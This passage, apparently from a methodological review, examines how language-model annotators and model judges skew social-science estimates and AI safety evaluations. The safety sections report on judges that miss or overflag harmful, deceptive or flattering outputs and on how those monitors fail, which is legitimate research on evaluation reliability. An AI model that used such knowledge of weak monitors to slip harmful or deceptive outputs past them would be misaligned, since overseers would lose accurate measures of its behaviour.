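Two other reanalyses show how much this depends on the task. In an experiment with 5,494 first and second graders at 30 American schools, some children received special lessons in science and social studies. Trained raters scored the children's argumentative essays, and their scores showed that the lessons improved the social studies essays, with an effect size of 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight models score the same essays. Every model's scores showed a significant improvement, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, all smaller than the original.

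A model's agreement with the human raters didn't predict how close its estimate would be. GPT-OSS 120B correlated most strongly with their scores, at 0.73, but gave a fairly small effect, while Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.65, gave the largest. An effect depends on the gap between two groups' average scores, and a model can rank essays well while scoring one group slightly more harshly.

The other reanalysis used economic news from Russia's largest state television network. The original study had asked crowd workers whether each report attributed the news to Russian officials. By their labels, good news was about 24 percentage points more likely than bad news to be attributed to officials, which fits the theory that autocrats claim credit for success and blame failure on outsiders. Some of the eight models gave the same result, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B linked officials more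 often to bad news.

Gemma had come closest to the human result on the essays, so a model's success in one study did not predict its success in the next. The television task probably leaves more to interpretation than the essay task, where the models had a detailed rubric describing what to look for. For example, a report that mentions a minister during a price rise may blame the minister or only quote them. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 29% to 66% of the reports, and the crowd workers' reading may not be the only reasonable one.

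Comparing several models may not expose the problem, because they can all be wrong in the same direction. In one dataset in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), all ten estimates based on generative language models were positive, eight of them significantly so, while the human labels gave a negative estimate. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, matched the human result. In another task, the best language models also came close to the human result.

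### Exaggerated effects in political news

Random errors shrink effects, but a model can also exaggerate effects when it relies more heavily than people do on the feature a researcher is studying. AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of American news, has experts label articles as left, center or right. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested whether an article's tone toward a topic affects that label, and whether the answer depends on who assigns the label.

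Llama 3.3 70B scored each article's tone toward the topics it covered. Chatterjee then combined the same scores with each of four sets of political labels, which came from the experts, Llama, GPT-4o mini, and a GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on labeled articles. All of these models are now old.

The first version of the study covered 1,265 articles and grouped related topics together. Tone had no significant effect for any group of topics in the experts' labels, but it had a significant effect for three groups in the fine-tuned model's labels. This happened even though the fine-tuned model matched the experts far better than the other two models did. Chatterjee concluded that the model had learned a shortcut from fine-tuning that people don't use.

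A larger version with 9,830 articles changed that conclusion. Chatterjee found significant effects for six topics in all four sets of labels, including the experts'. A warmer tone toward Donald Trump or the Republican Party moved the label to the right, and a warmer tone toward Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party or healthcare moved it to the left. The earlier sample was probably too small to detect the effect in the experts' labels.

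The main remaining difference was that the models without fine-tuning generally gave effects two to three times as large as the experts' labels did. The table compares articles with a fairly warm tone toward Trump (the 75th percentile) to those with a fairly cool one (the 25th). A shift of 1 is a full step, such as from center to right.

| Who labeled the articles | Shift to the right |
|---|---|
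| Experts | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |

Here fine-tuning brought the model closer to the experts, the opposite of what the first version had suggested. But the experts' estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.27, so GPT-4o mini's estimate is compatible with it. Llama's estimate is outside the interval, but Llama also scored the tone. If it wrongly scored an article as friendly to Trump, it might also have been more likely to label the article right-wing, which would inflate the effect. The study did not rewrite articles to change their tone, so the effect can be called causal only if the analysis accounted for everything else that influences both tone and label.

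### Which findings to trust

Changing the annotator usually doesn't change the direction of a large effect. The lessons improved children's essays according to all eight models' scores, and all four sets of AllSides labels gave the same direction on the six partisan topics. The size of an effect varies much more. Among the models that scored the essays, the largest estimate was nearly twice the smallest. In the comparison of tone toward Trump, the largest estimate from the four sets of AllSides labels was more than twice the smallest.

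Rankings are fairly reliable when the items are far apart. If a model has the same error rates for every newspaper, it will rank the newspapers correctly on a given label, even if it over-assigns that label to all of them. A ranking of different labels is less reliable, because each label has its own error rates. Suppose that 5% of texts express fear and 10% express anger. If a model misses 10% of both and has a false alarm rate of 10% for fear and 2% for anger, it will find fear in 14% of the texts and anger in 11%, reversing the order. If anger appeared in 40% of the texts, the order would stay correct.

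Model labels most easily change estimates of how common something is. A claim that 30% of comments are hostile depends on the model's threshold, and in the German study of TikTok comments, changing only the prompt moved GPT-5.2's figure from 30% to 22%. Small gaps between groups can also change easily, because a slight difference in error rates can create or erase them. Soria's best models matched the human labels on the direction of demographic patterns only about 80% of the time.

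When two groups are the same size, labeling errors can change the difference between them by at most twice the share of mislabeled texts. A gap of 24 points is therefore certain to keep its direction only if fewer than 12% of the labels are wrong. For the Russian television reports, no two sets of labels agreed on more than 71% of cases, so even a 24-point gap was not certain to keep its direction.

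## Do model judges distort safety evaluations?

To measure how often a new model helps with dangerous requests, deceives users or breaks its own rules, a safety evaluation usually sends it hundreds or thousands of prompts and reports the share of harmful outputs. Few teams have people read every output, so a model judge often decides which ones count as harmful. The reported rate then depends on the judge's threshold as well as on the tested model's behavior. Compared with human labels, some judges overstate harm and others understate it. When harm is rare, even a fairly accurate judge can flag more harmless outputs than harmful ones.

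Researchers often leave the definition of harm to the judge too. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Of these, 35 used a language model as a judge and 39 used a specialized safety classifier, but only 13 used human annotators. Five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

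Many judges return a score, and researchers choose how high it must be for an output to count as harmful. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older model, rate 1,040 responses from 1 to 5. They found that 4.6% of the responses were harmful when they counted scores of 3 or more, but only 1.3% were when they counted just the 5s, as some papers do.

The lower cutoff flagged 4.6% of responses, the same share as the human labels. But its kappa of 0.65 with those labels implies that about a third of its flags were on responses the annotator had judged harmless, and that it missed about as many the annotator had judged harmful. With another prompt, which asked for a score from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% across cutoffs because the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale.

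### Errors in both directions

Three papers report enough detail to count both kinds of error. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety method for models that take spoken questions, and had people label 500 outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) had people label 200 replies to harmful requests in the same way.

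For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about human rights, such as whether a state may accept a death row prisoner who volunteers for medical experiments. Two experts labeled whether each answer was consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four model judges then graded the same answers. The table excludes answers that the experts called partly consistent and shows the judges' results with the shortest prompt.

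| Outputs | Judge | Flagged by people | Flagged by judge | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to spoken questions | Mistral 7B, trained on human safety labels | 186 of 500 | 226 | 3 | 43 |
| Replies to harmful requests | GPT-4o mini | 112 of 200 | 100 | 13 | 1 |
| Answers on human rights | GPT-4o mini | 1,098 of 3,356 | 1,251 | 115 | 268 |
| Answers on human rights | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,098 of 3,356 | 1,133 | 189 | 224 |
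| Answers on human rights | Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,098 of 3,355 | 960 | 272 | 134 |
| Answers on human rights | Fanar, Qatar's national model | 406 of 2,178 | 147 | 278 | 19 |

GPT-4o mini flagged fewer harmful replies than people did but more human rights violations, so researchers who validate a judge on one kind of harm can't infer which way it will err on another.

In all 43 false alarms in the speech study, the model had clearly refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a legal alternative. The judge seems to have reacted to the topic each time. Lin and colleagues reasonably conclude that their reported rates of harm are upper bounds, but the error rate from the human check doesn't apply to the main results. The judge's false alarm rate was 14% in the check. On one set of 520 requests, it flagged only 0.6% of the outputs from a model protected by the new method,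 so its false alarm rate there must have been far lower. The rate probably depends on how often a model explains its refusals.

The harm rates that Kumar and colleagues report may be more than the "mild under-estimates" they describe. People reviewed 100 replies that the judge had called safe and found 13 harmful. Overall, the judge flagged about 22% of replies after standard safety training and 6% after the paper's new method. If 13% of the replies it called safe were harmful in both groups, the true rates would be about 32% and 18%. These estimates are probably too high, since the reviewed sample included replies from models without safety training, which may account for many of the misses. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many misses came from each group of models. The same judge had selected the training data, so the trained models may have learned to produce the kinds of harm it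 overlooks.

In the human rights study, Gemini missed violations about as often as it flagged them wrongly. Raad and colleagues write that misses outnumbered false alarms with every prompt, but their counts show more false alarms with the shortest prompt and almost equal numbers with a more detailed one. Misses clearly outnumbered false alarms only after they added four examples.

Fanar missed more than two thirds of the violations it graded. Its safety filter also blocked it from grading 63% of the answers the experts considered violations, but only 22% of the others. A researcher who dropped the ungraded answers would therefore understate the rate of violations even if Fanar graded the rest perfectly.

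The judges also disagreed widely about the 711 partly consistent answers. With the more detailed prompt, which named principles such as dignity and non-discrimination, GPT-4o mini classed 62% of them as violations, Gemini 55%, Grok 47% and Fanar 9%. The experts' own labels don't settle which of these shares is right. (The experts had also written the questions, which may have influenced how they read the answers.)

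### The same responses, eight evaluators

Wan and colleagues had eight evaluators grade the same 1,040 responses from two old models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One evaluator searched for refusal phrases and counted any response without one as harmful, three were safety classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different prompts. One of the researchers also labeled all the responses by hand and found 48 harmful.

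The evaluators all agreed that 918 of the responses were harmless and 10 were harmful. They disagreed only on the other 112, but these included 39 of the 48 harmful responses. The table gives the errors of four evaluators.

| Evaluator | Misses, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Reported rate (human rate 4.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
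| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

Of these four, OpenAI Moderation came closest to the human rate, but only 13 of its 58 flags were correct. Its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, as Zephyr's did on hate speech.

Some of the differences come from how harm is defined. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation. Llama 3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. A stricter rule could count it as harmful because the model did what the user asked. The human annotator counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly lead to harm, but counted any reply that gave steps for weapons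 or hacking, even if the steps wouldn't work.

Other differences are mistakes under any definition. OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, much as the judge in the speech study flagged refusals that explained a danger. The GPT-4o judge given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer came closest to the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. Those labels came from one person, so we can't tell how much a second annotator would have disagreed.

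### When harmful outputs are rare

Developers often look for behavior that is much rarer than it is in these samples. Suppose a model produces 10,000 transcripts, of which 0.5% are harmful, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
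| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The judge's flags give a rate of 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, and only about 18% of them are correct. Its raw agreement with the true labels is still 98%.

The reported rate also barely changes when the model improves. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.25%, the judge's figure falls only from 2.4% to 2.2%. With 10,000 transcripts from before the change and 10,000 from after, the improvement would be statistically significant using correct labels (p = 0.004) but not using the judge's (p = 0.30). The judge would flag 2% of transcripts even from a model that never produced a harmful one, so a developer who had promised to release the model only if the rate was below 1% could never meet that condition with this judge.

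These error rates are realistic. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard missed 6% of harmful responses and flagged 2% of harmless ones. Because 4.6% of the responses were harmful, about 69% of its flags were correct. If only 0.5% had been harmful, about 19% of its flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in a much larger set of outputs. People labeled 6,642 outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but the counts fit its report that the number of outputs fell as the harm score rose.) The annotators were not especially lenient, since they counted partial compliance as harmful even when the instructions would not have worked.

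Four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, then graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and on average did only slightly better than chance. This result probably exaggerates how badly judges do on ordinary outputs, because StrongREJECT had already marked every harmless output in the subset as harmful, and judges often make the same errors. The study also can't measure how often StrongREJECT misses harmful outputs, since nobody labeled the outputs it had marked safe.

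False alarms also build up when an evaluation generates many outputs per prompt and counts a failure if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless outputs. Outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the real chance is probably lower, but still much higher than 2%.

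A small validation can't rule this problem out. For half the flags in the 10,000-transcript example to be right, the judge's false alarm rate would have to be about 0.45%. A researcher would need to check more than 650 harmless transcripts and find no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. The speech study checked 314 harmless outputs, and Kumar and colleagues checked 88.

### Deception and emotional dependence

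Some safety evaluations test for qualities like deception, which are harder to define than help with a dangerous request. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) used GPT-5 Nano to judge whether models' answers were deceptive. The judge received the question, the model's reasoning, its final answer and a reference answer.

On 231 answers that people had also labeled, the judge had 94% precision and 89% recall, so it labeled about 6% fewer answers deceptive than people did. Those figures imply that people labeled about two thirds of the sample deceptive. The judge missed about 11% of the answers that people labeled deceptive and wrongly flagged about 11% of the rest. If these error rates held in a collection where 10% of answers were deceptive, the judge would flag about 19%, nearly double the true share.

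The judge and the annotators also used different definitions of deception. The annotators had instructions not to infer intent and to call an answer deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression. The judge needed evidence that the model was deliberately misleading someone. The judge's narrower definition may explain why it flagged slightly fewer answers.

Asad and colleagues then gave three newer judges the same instructions and 600 answers, half of which GPT-5 Nano had flagged as deceptive. The published agreement scores imply that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 47%, GPT-5.6 Luna about 45% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only about 25%. All three flagged fewer answers than GPT-5 Nano because they were stricter about what counts as deception. Nobody checked these 600 answers by hand, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5 Nano flagged too many or Gemini too few.

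*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behavior that could make users emotionally dependent, such as flattering them or claiming to have feelings. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with people 86.7% of the time in a check on 90 responses, while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. In a second check on 180 responses, the figures were 82.2% and 86.7%.

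These averages combine behaviors with very different rates of agreement. Claude matched people on 97.5% of comparisons about invented personal details, such as having a body or a home. It matched them on only 70% of comparisons about flattery, although two people agreed with each other 90% of the time. The check included just 20 responses per behavior, so the figures are rough.

GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude and agreed with people less often, on 71.7% of comparisons in the second check. Across the full results, it judged that 79% of responses tried to prolong the conversation unnecessarily, compared with 49% for Claude. In the human check, GPT-5.4 agreed with people about this behavior 57.5% of the time, and Claude did 82.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 probably over-assigned this label, but Huang and colleagues report agreement rates, not how often people applied the label.

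### When comparisons between systems survive

A biased judge can still rank two systems correctly. If its error rates are the same for both, the measured gap between them shrinks but keeps its direction.

In EUDAIMONIA, the choice of judge affected models' violation rates much more than their rankings. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same responses as Claude, and the correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.96. All three ranked Grok 4.7 best, GPT-6 Astra second and Grok 3 worst. But GPT-5.4 gave every model a higher violation rate than Claude did, by 2 to 13 percentage points.

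Closer comparisons were less reliable:

| Model tested | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.6% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.1% | 44.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 44.3% | 35.5% |
| Grok 3 | 67.9% | 70.6% | 62.5% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than GPT-4o when Claude or Gemini was the judge, but slightly worse when GPT-5.4 was. If a developer switched judges between evaluations, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate could fall from 44.9% to 30.1%, which would look like an improvement even though its responses hadn't changed.

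A judge may also favor models from its own company. Claude was more lenient than GPT-5.4 toward all the models, but the difference was 5.6 points larger for Anthropic's models than for the others. The two judges also differed more on other companies' low-violation models, which explains part of this gap but leaves about 4 points unexplained for the Claude Opus models. Claude may be lenient toward Anthropic's models, or GPT-5.4 may be harsh on them. Determining which would require enough human labels to compare the judges' errors for each company's models.

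A model judge can distort a comparison between systems when its error rate differs between them. In Wan and colleagues' study, human labels showed little difference between Llama 2 (4.2% harmful) and Llama 3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer than Llama 2 (1.9% versus 4.4%), mostly because it missed Llama 3's misinformation. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more dangerous (7.7% versus 3.5%), mostly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals. By contrast, all eight evaluators agreed on which of two test conditions produced more harmful output, because the gap was at least 58 percentage points.

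When a behavior is rare, a small difference in the judge's error rates can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose the true rate is 0.5% for system A and 0.25% for system B, but the judge's false alarm rate is 2.0% on A and 2.5% on B, perhaps because B's refusals include longer explanations. If the judge misses 10% of true cases on both, the measured rate is 2.4% for A and 2.7% for B, so the safer system looks worse.

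The usual confidence interval describes how much a rate might change with a different sample of prompts, but it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing a judge. For the same 520 Llama 3 responses, the 95% interval is 1.0% to 3.5% with the HarmBench classifier and 5.7% to 10.3% with OpenAI Moderation, so the two intervals don't overlap.

The judge's prompt also adds uncertainty, but in the human rights study it mattered less than the choice of judge. For GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Grok, changing the prompt moved the share of answers flagged by at most 3 percentage points. Changing the judge while keeping the shortest prompt moved it by up to 9 points. Asking the chatbots more questions would narrow the confidence interval around each rate, but the judges would still disagree by about as much.

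## Can better instructions or human review bring the labels into line?

Clearer definitions and a few labeled examples often bring a model's labels closer to people's, but researchers seldom report whether the model then applies fewer labels. Human review is a limited safeguard because reviewers tend to accept the model's suggestions. This moves the human labels toward the model's, so over-assignment seems to shrink even though the model's labels haven't changed.

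Rewording a prompt without adding information usually does little to bring a model's labels closer to human ones. With every prompt Kotte tested, Mistral and Qwen labeled a far larger share of the data as hate speech than humans did. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, prompt choices explained very little of the risk of a wrong conclusion.

### Fuller definitions

In tests for the CatLLM software, Soria got the largest improvement by replacing short category names with descriptions, which raised accuracy by several percentage points across four models and four surveys. cat.survey's guide to one of the CatLLM packages, *Classifying Open-Ended Survey Responses*, recommends "Family: relocating to be near family, having a child, divorce" instead of just "Family".

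A gain of that size would remove only part of the over-assignment. Suppose each answer has one correct category out of six, and a model assigns it along with an average of 0.67 wrong ones. If better definitions raise accuracy by three points across the six categories, the model makes 0.18 fewer errors per answer, and its excess falls from 67% to 49%. If the model also misses correct labels, some of the gain could come from adding them, which would raise the number of labels it assigns. Soria's guidance gives the gain only as accuracy, so we can't tell how much the definitions reduced over-assignment.

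A definition's content probably matters more than its length. After finding that all 21 models over-assigned, Soria made CatLLM default to definitions that state what a category excludes as well as what it includes. Exclusions should raise a model's threshold for assigning a label. A list of what counts, like the one for "Family", gives the model more to match and could lower the threshold. Casanova and colleagues' narrow and broad definitions of hate speech had these opposite effects.

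Definitions help most when the model doesn't already know the concept. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, used codebooks from economics experiments in which players exchanged messages. In one of three tasks, GPT-5.4 decided whether a message contained a promise. In the other two, it judged how many steps ahead a player was thinking about the others' choices, on a scale from game theory. The table shows how often its labels matched the human ones.

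| GPT-5.4 received | Promises | Strategic thinking, voting game | Strategic thinking, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instructions | 73% | 47% | 50% |
| Full codebook, no examples | 74% | 81% | 81% |
| One-line instructions and examples | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Full codebook and examples | 88% | 84% | 82% |

The full codebook barely helped with identifying promises, an everyday idea, but raised accuracy on strategic thinking by more than 30 points. Hatefulness and sadness are more like promises, so a longer definition may help less with them. Claude Haiku 5.5 over-assigned "toxic" even with the crowd raters' own definitions. But a vague codebook can limit how well both people and models label, as rewriting the codebook for advice to Cold War presidents showed.

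Çelebi and Penczynski tested only messages on which two human annotators had agreed, so their results provide little evidence about ambiguous texts. They also report accuracy, which doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 found too many promises or too few.

Other popular techniques, such as changing the layout of the prompt or telling the model that it was an expert, had no consistent effect. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length made no significant difference when it had the full codebook, and lowered its accuracy on the voting game by 11.5 points when it had one-line instructions. Soria also found no benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

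In Soria's tests, accuracy fell by one to two points when a model checked its own answers, mainly because the model withdrew correct labels. When a model over-assigns, withdrawing labels brings its total closer to the human one, so a researcher who looked only at the total might think the check had worked.

Soria also recommends adding an "Other" category, which improved precision in the survey tests but doesn't always work. GPT-4o hardly used "Other" for the German survey answers, while three of the four models in *MultiSoc-4D* used it too often.

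### Examples in the prompt

Examples can show a model where people draw the line, but they also suggest how common each label is. For *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror had six models, all now old, rate summaries of news articles. One rating was for consistency, meaning whether the summary sticks to the facts in the article. If we count any score below the maximum of 5 as finding a fault, people found one in 11% of cases and most of the models did in about 70%.

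Giving the models four randomly chosen examples with their human scores narrowed the gap, but the models may mostly have shifted their threshold. When 89% of scores are 5s, four random examples will all be 5s about 63% of the time, and a model can learn from them that a 5 is the normal score. The models' correlation with human scores also rose, but that figure seems to combine consistency with three other qualities. A model could raise it just by learning that consistency scores are usually high, without getting better at spotting inconsistent summaries.

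On the promise task, adding 21 examples to the full codebook raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14 points. The examples may have helped the model distinguish cases that fit the label from those that don't, but a change in its threshold for assigning the label can alone have nearly as large an effect, as in the calculation for Mistral on hate speech. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to report miss and false alarm rates with and without the examples.

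Random examples work less well for rare labels. If 2.5% of texts have a label, as with "not in my backyard" in the homelessness data, there is a 90% chance that none of four random examples will have it. A researcher can add examples that do, but if half the examples have the label, they may suggest that it is common. Examples can also lower accuracy. On ratings of chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, four examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 65% to 55%, though they raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 55% to 66%.

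### Would a replacement test catch over-assignment?

After improving a prompt, researchers need to decide whether the model is good enough to replace human annotators. Calderon and colleagues designed their test for this decision. It requires at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 texts that all of them have labeled. For tasks with fixed labels, it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
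2. For each text, count how many of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as the person left out. Whichever has more matches wins the text. If they tie, both win.
3. Calculate the share of texts that the model won and the share that the person won.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. Then test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result.
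5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

A model can pass this test and still over-assign badly. Suppose three experts agree completely on 100 texts and apply a label to five of them, while a model applies it to the same five and ten others. The model ties with each expert on 90 texts and loses on the other ten, so it wins or ties on 90% of texts and the expert does so on 100%. The 10-point gap is well within the 20-point allowance, and the result is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The model passes against all three experts although it labels three times as many texts as each of them does.

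An annotator who never applied the label would do even better, losing on only five texts. Calderon and colleagues suggest reweighting the texts when one label is much more common than another. If the five labeled texts together counted as much as the other 95, that annotator would fail. But the over-assigning model's gap would shrink from 10 points to about 5, so it would pass more easily.

The test has a similar weakness with ratings of summaries. Without examples, only the small model Mistral 7B passed on consistency, because it gave 5s about as often as people did. But its correlation with human scores across all four qualities was 0.12, the lowest of the six models. The other models failed on consistency, so the test can detect a large difference in how often annotators use a common score, but it is much less sensitive to extra uses of a rare label.

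The test doesn't check how many labels a model assigns in total, but researchers who run it can count the labels on the same texts without collecting more annotations. In the example, they would find 5 labels from each expert and 15 from the model.

### When people review the model's labels

Another common remedy is to have people check the model's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this with a preregistered experiment. The texts were 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health services and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Crowd workers could apply any of 20 labels, such as "basing decisions on data".

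Some workers labeled the excerpts without help. Others saw GPT-4's labels listed under each excerpt, listed with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Five workers labeled each excerpt in each of the four conditions. The team repeated parts of the experiment with labels from Llama 3.1 70B and with conversations from Boston. According to the published version of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 350 people produced 7,000 annotations in all. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

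GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others.

Workers also adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions. Without seeing GPT-4's labels, a majority of the five workers chose only 40% of them. When the form showed the labels, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were presented. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't make them noticeably more skeptical.

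This can spread a doubtful label. For example, a speaker praising a place called Phipps says, "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that." GPT-4 suggested the label "employers", which the codebook reserves for passages where someone's workplace influenced a decision about their health. The excerpt mentions jobs but no such decision.

GPT-4 seems to have applied more labels than people overall. It gave 458 labels according to the counts in the paper's appendix, 37% more than the 334 that a majority of unassisted workers gave. The 37% is approximate, because some of these counts don't fit the published F1 scores. GPT-4's suggestions also changed which labels were common. Unassisted workers applied "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while workers who saw the suggestions applied it to 19. With the suggestions, a researcher would have ranked data among people's main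 personal motives in deciding about vaccination, instead of concluding that it rarely influenced them.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. For the label about trust in community organizations, F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels.

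### How review hides over-assignment

In the invented example from the first section, people labeled 100 of 1,000 texts hateful and a model labeled 180, of which 90 matched. Now suppose people see the model's answers before deciding, and accept 80% of the answers they would otherwise have rejected. They then label 72 of the model's 90 extra texts hateful, and no longer label 8 of the 10 texts that the model missed.

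| Human labels used as the reference | Labeled by people | Labeled by model | Model's excess | Model's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made without seeing the model's labels | 100 | 180 | 80% | 50% |
| Made after seeing them | 164 | 180 | 10% | 90% |

Measured against the reviewed labels, the model seems to over-assign by only 10%, and its false alarm rate appears to be about 2% instead of 10%. A team that checked its model this way would probably conclude that the problem was minor, and would publish a prevalence of 16% or 18% when independent readers would have found 10%.

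The model's suggestions may still have improved the labels in some respects. People overlook things, and a suggestion may point them to a label they agree with but would have missed. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels for comparison, so their experiment can't show how many of the adopted suggestions were right. Experts might resist poor suggestions better than crowd workers do. But even if some changes were improvements, labels that people made with the model's help can't serve as an independent check on that model.

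### Labeling first, seeing the model's answer later

A small comparison seems to suggest that reviewing a model's labels does little harm. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators corrected the labels that DeepSeek-V3, an older model, had given to 40 Polish texts, with 24 labels per text, mostly for emotions. Agreement between the annotators and the model was 70% to 80%. When the annotators later worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team returned to reviewing the model's labels for another 160 texts.

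This is weak evidence that review is safe. The paper doesn't report the size of the drop or whether the blind round used new texts. If it used the same ones, the annotators had already seen the model's answers. The time saved is plausible, since correcting 24 filled-in answers takes less work than starting from a blank form. But the New York form also listed many labels, and reviewing them saved no time.

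The simplest safeguard is to have people label a random sample of texts without seeing the model's labels, and to judge the model only against that sample. If people review the model's labels on the remaining texts, the team can compare how common each label is in the two sets. If a label is much more common in the reviewed texts, the model's labels have probably influenced the reviewers.

Annotators can also record their own label first, then see the model's and decide whether to change theirs. The first labels are an independent reference, and the changes may reveal what people missed. To find out how far annotators defer to the model, researchers could mix in some false suggestions that the codebook clearly rules out. If annotators accept many of these, their other changes are poor evidence that the model was right.

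## How can a study correct for the difference that remains?

With an improved codebook and prompt, a model may still apply a label to more texts than people do. If people and the model both label the same random sample of the texts, a researcher can correct the total count for that label, but not the individual labels.

In the running example, people would label 10% of texts hateful and the model labels 18%, with a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 10% each. Suppose the collection now holds a million posts. The model labels all of them, and people label a random 500 without seeing the model's answers. On average, the sample looks like this:

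| | Model applies the label | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People apply the label | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| People do not | 45 | 405 | 450 |
| Total | 90 | 410 | 500 |

### Working back from the error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the older of the two main corrections in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the prevalence formula for the true value:

corrected prevalence = (model prevalence − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

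Here that is (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 removes the labels the model would assign even if no post were hateful. Dividing by 0.80 is necessary because each extra percentage point of hateful posts raises the model's figure by only 0.8 points.

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for model judges because the sample doesn't need to match the collection's prevalence. A researcher could fill half the sample with hateful posts and still get 10% for the collection, as long as the model's two error rates stayed the same. In simulations for *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points when only the prevalence changed.

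The correction fails when the error rates themselves come from a different population. Suppose the researcher measures them on news comments, where the miss rate is still 10% but the false alarm rate differs from the 10% on the posts:

| False alarm rate on the news comments | Corrected prevalence for the posts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15.3% |
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 15% | 4.0% |
| 20% | −2.9% |

Differences this large are realistic, as Claude Haiku 5.5's much higher false alarm rate on comments containing "you" showed.

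*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a correction can make a comparison worse. Two LLM judges graded answers to biology questions from two older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the results with the same error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

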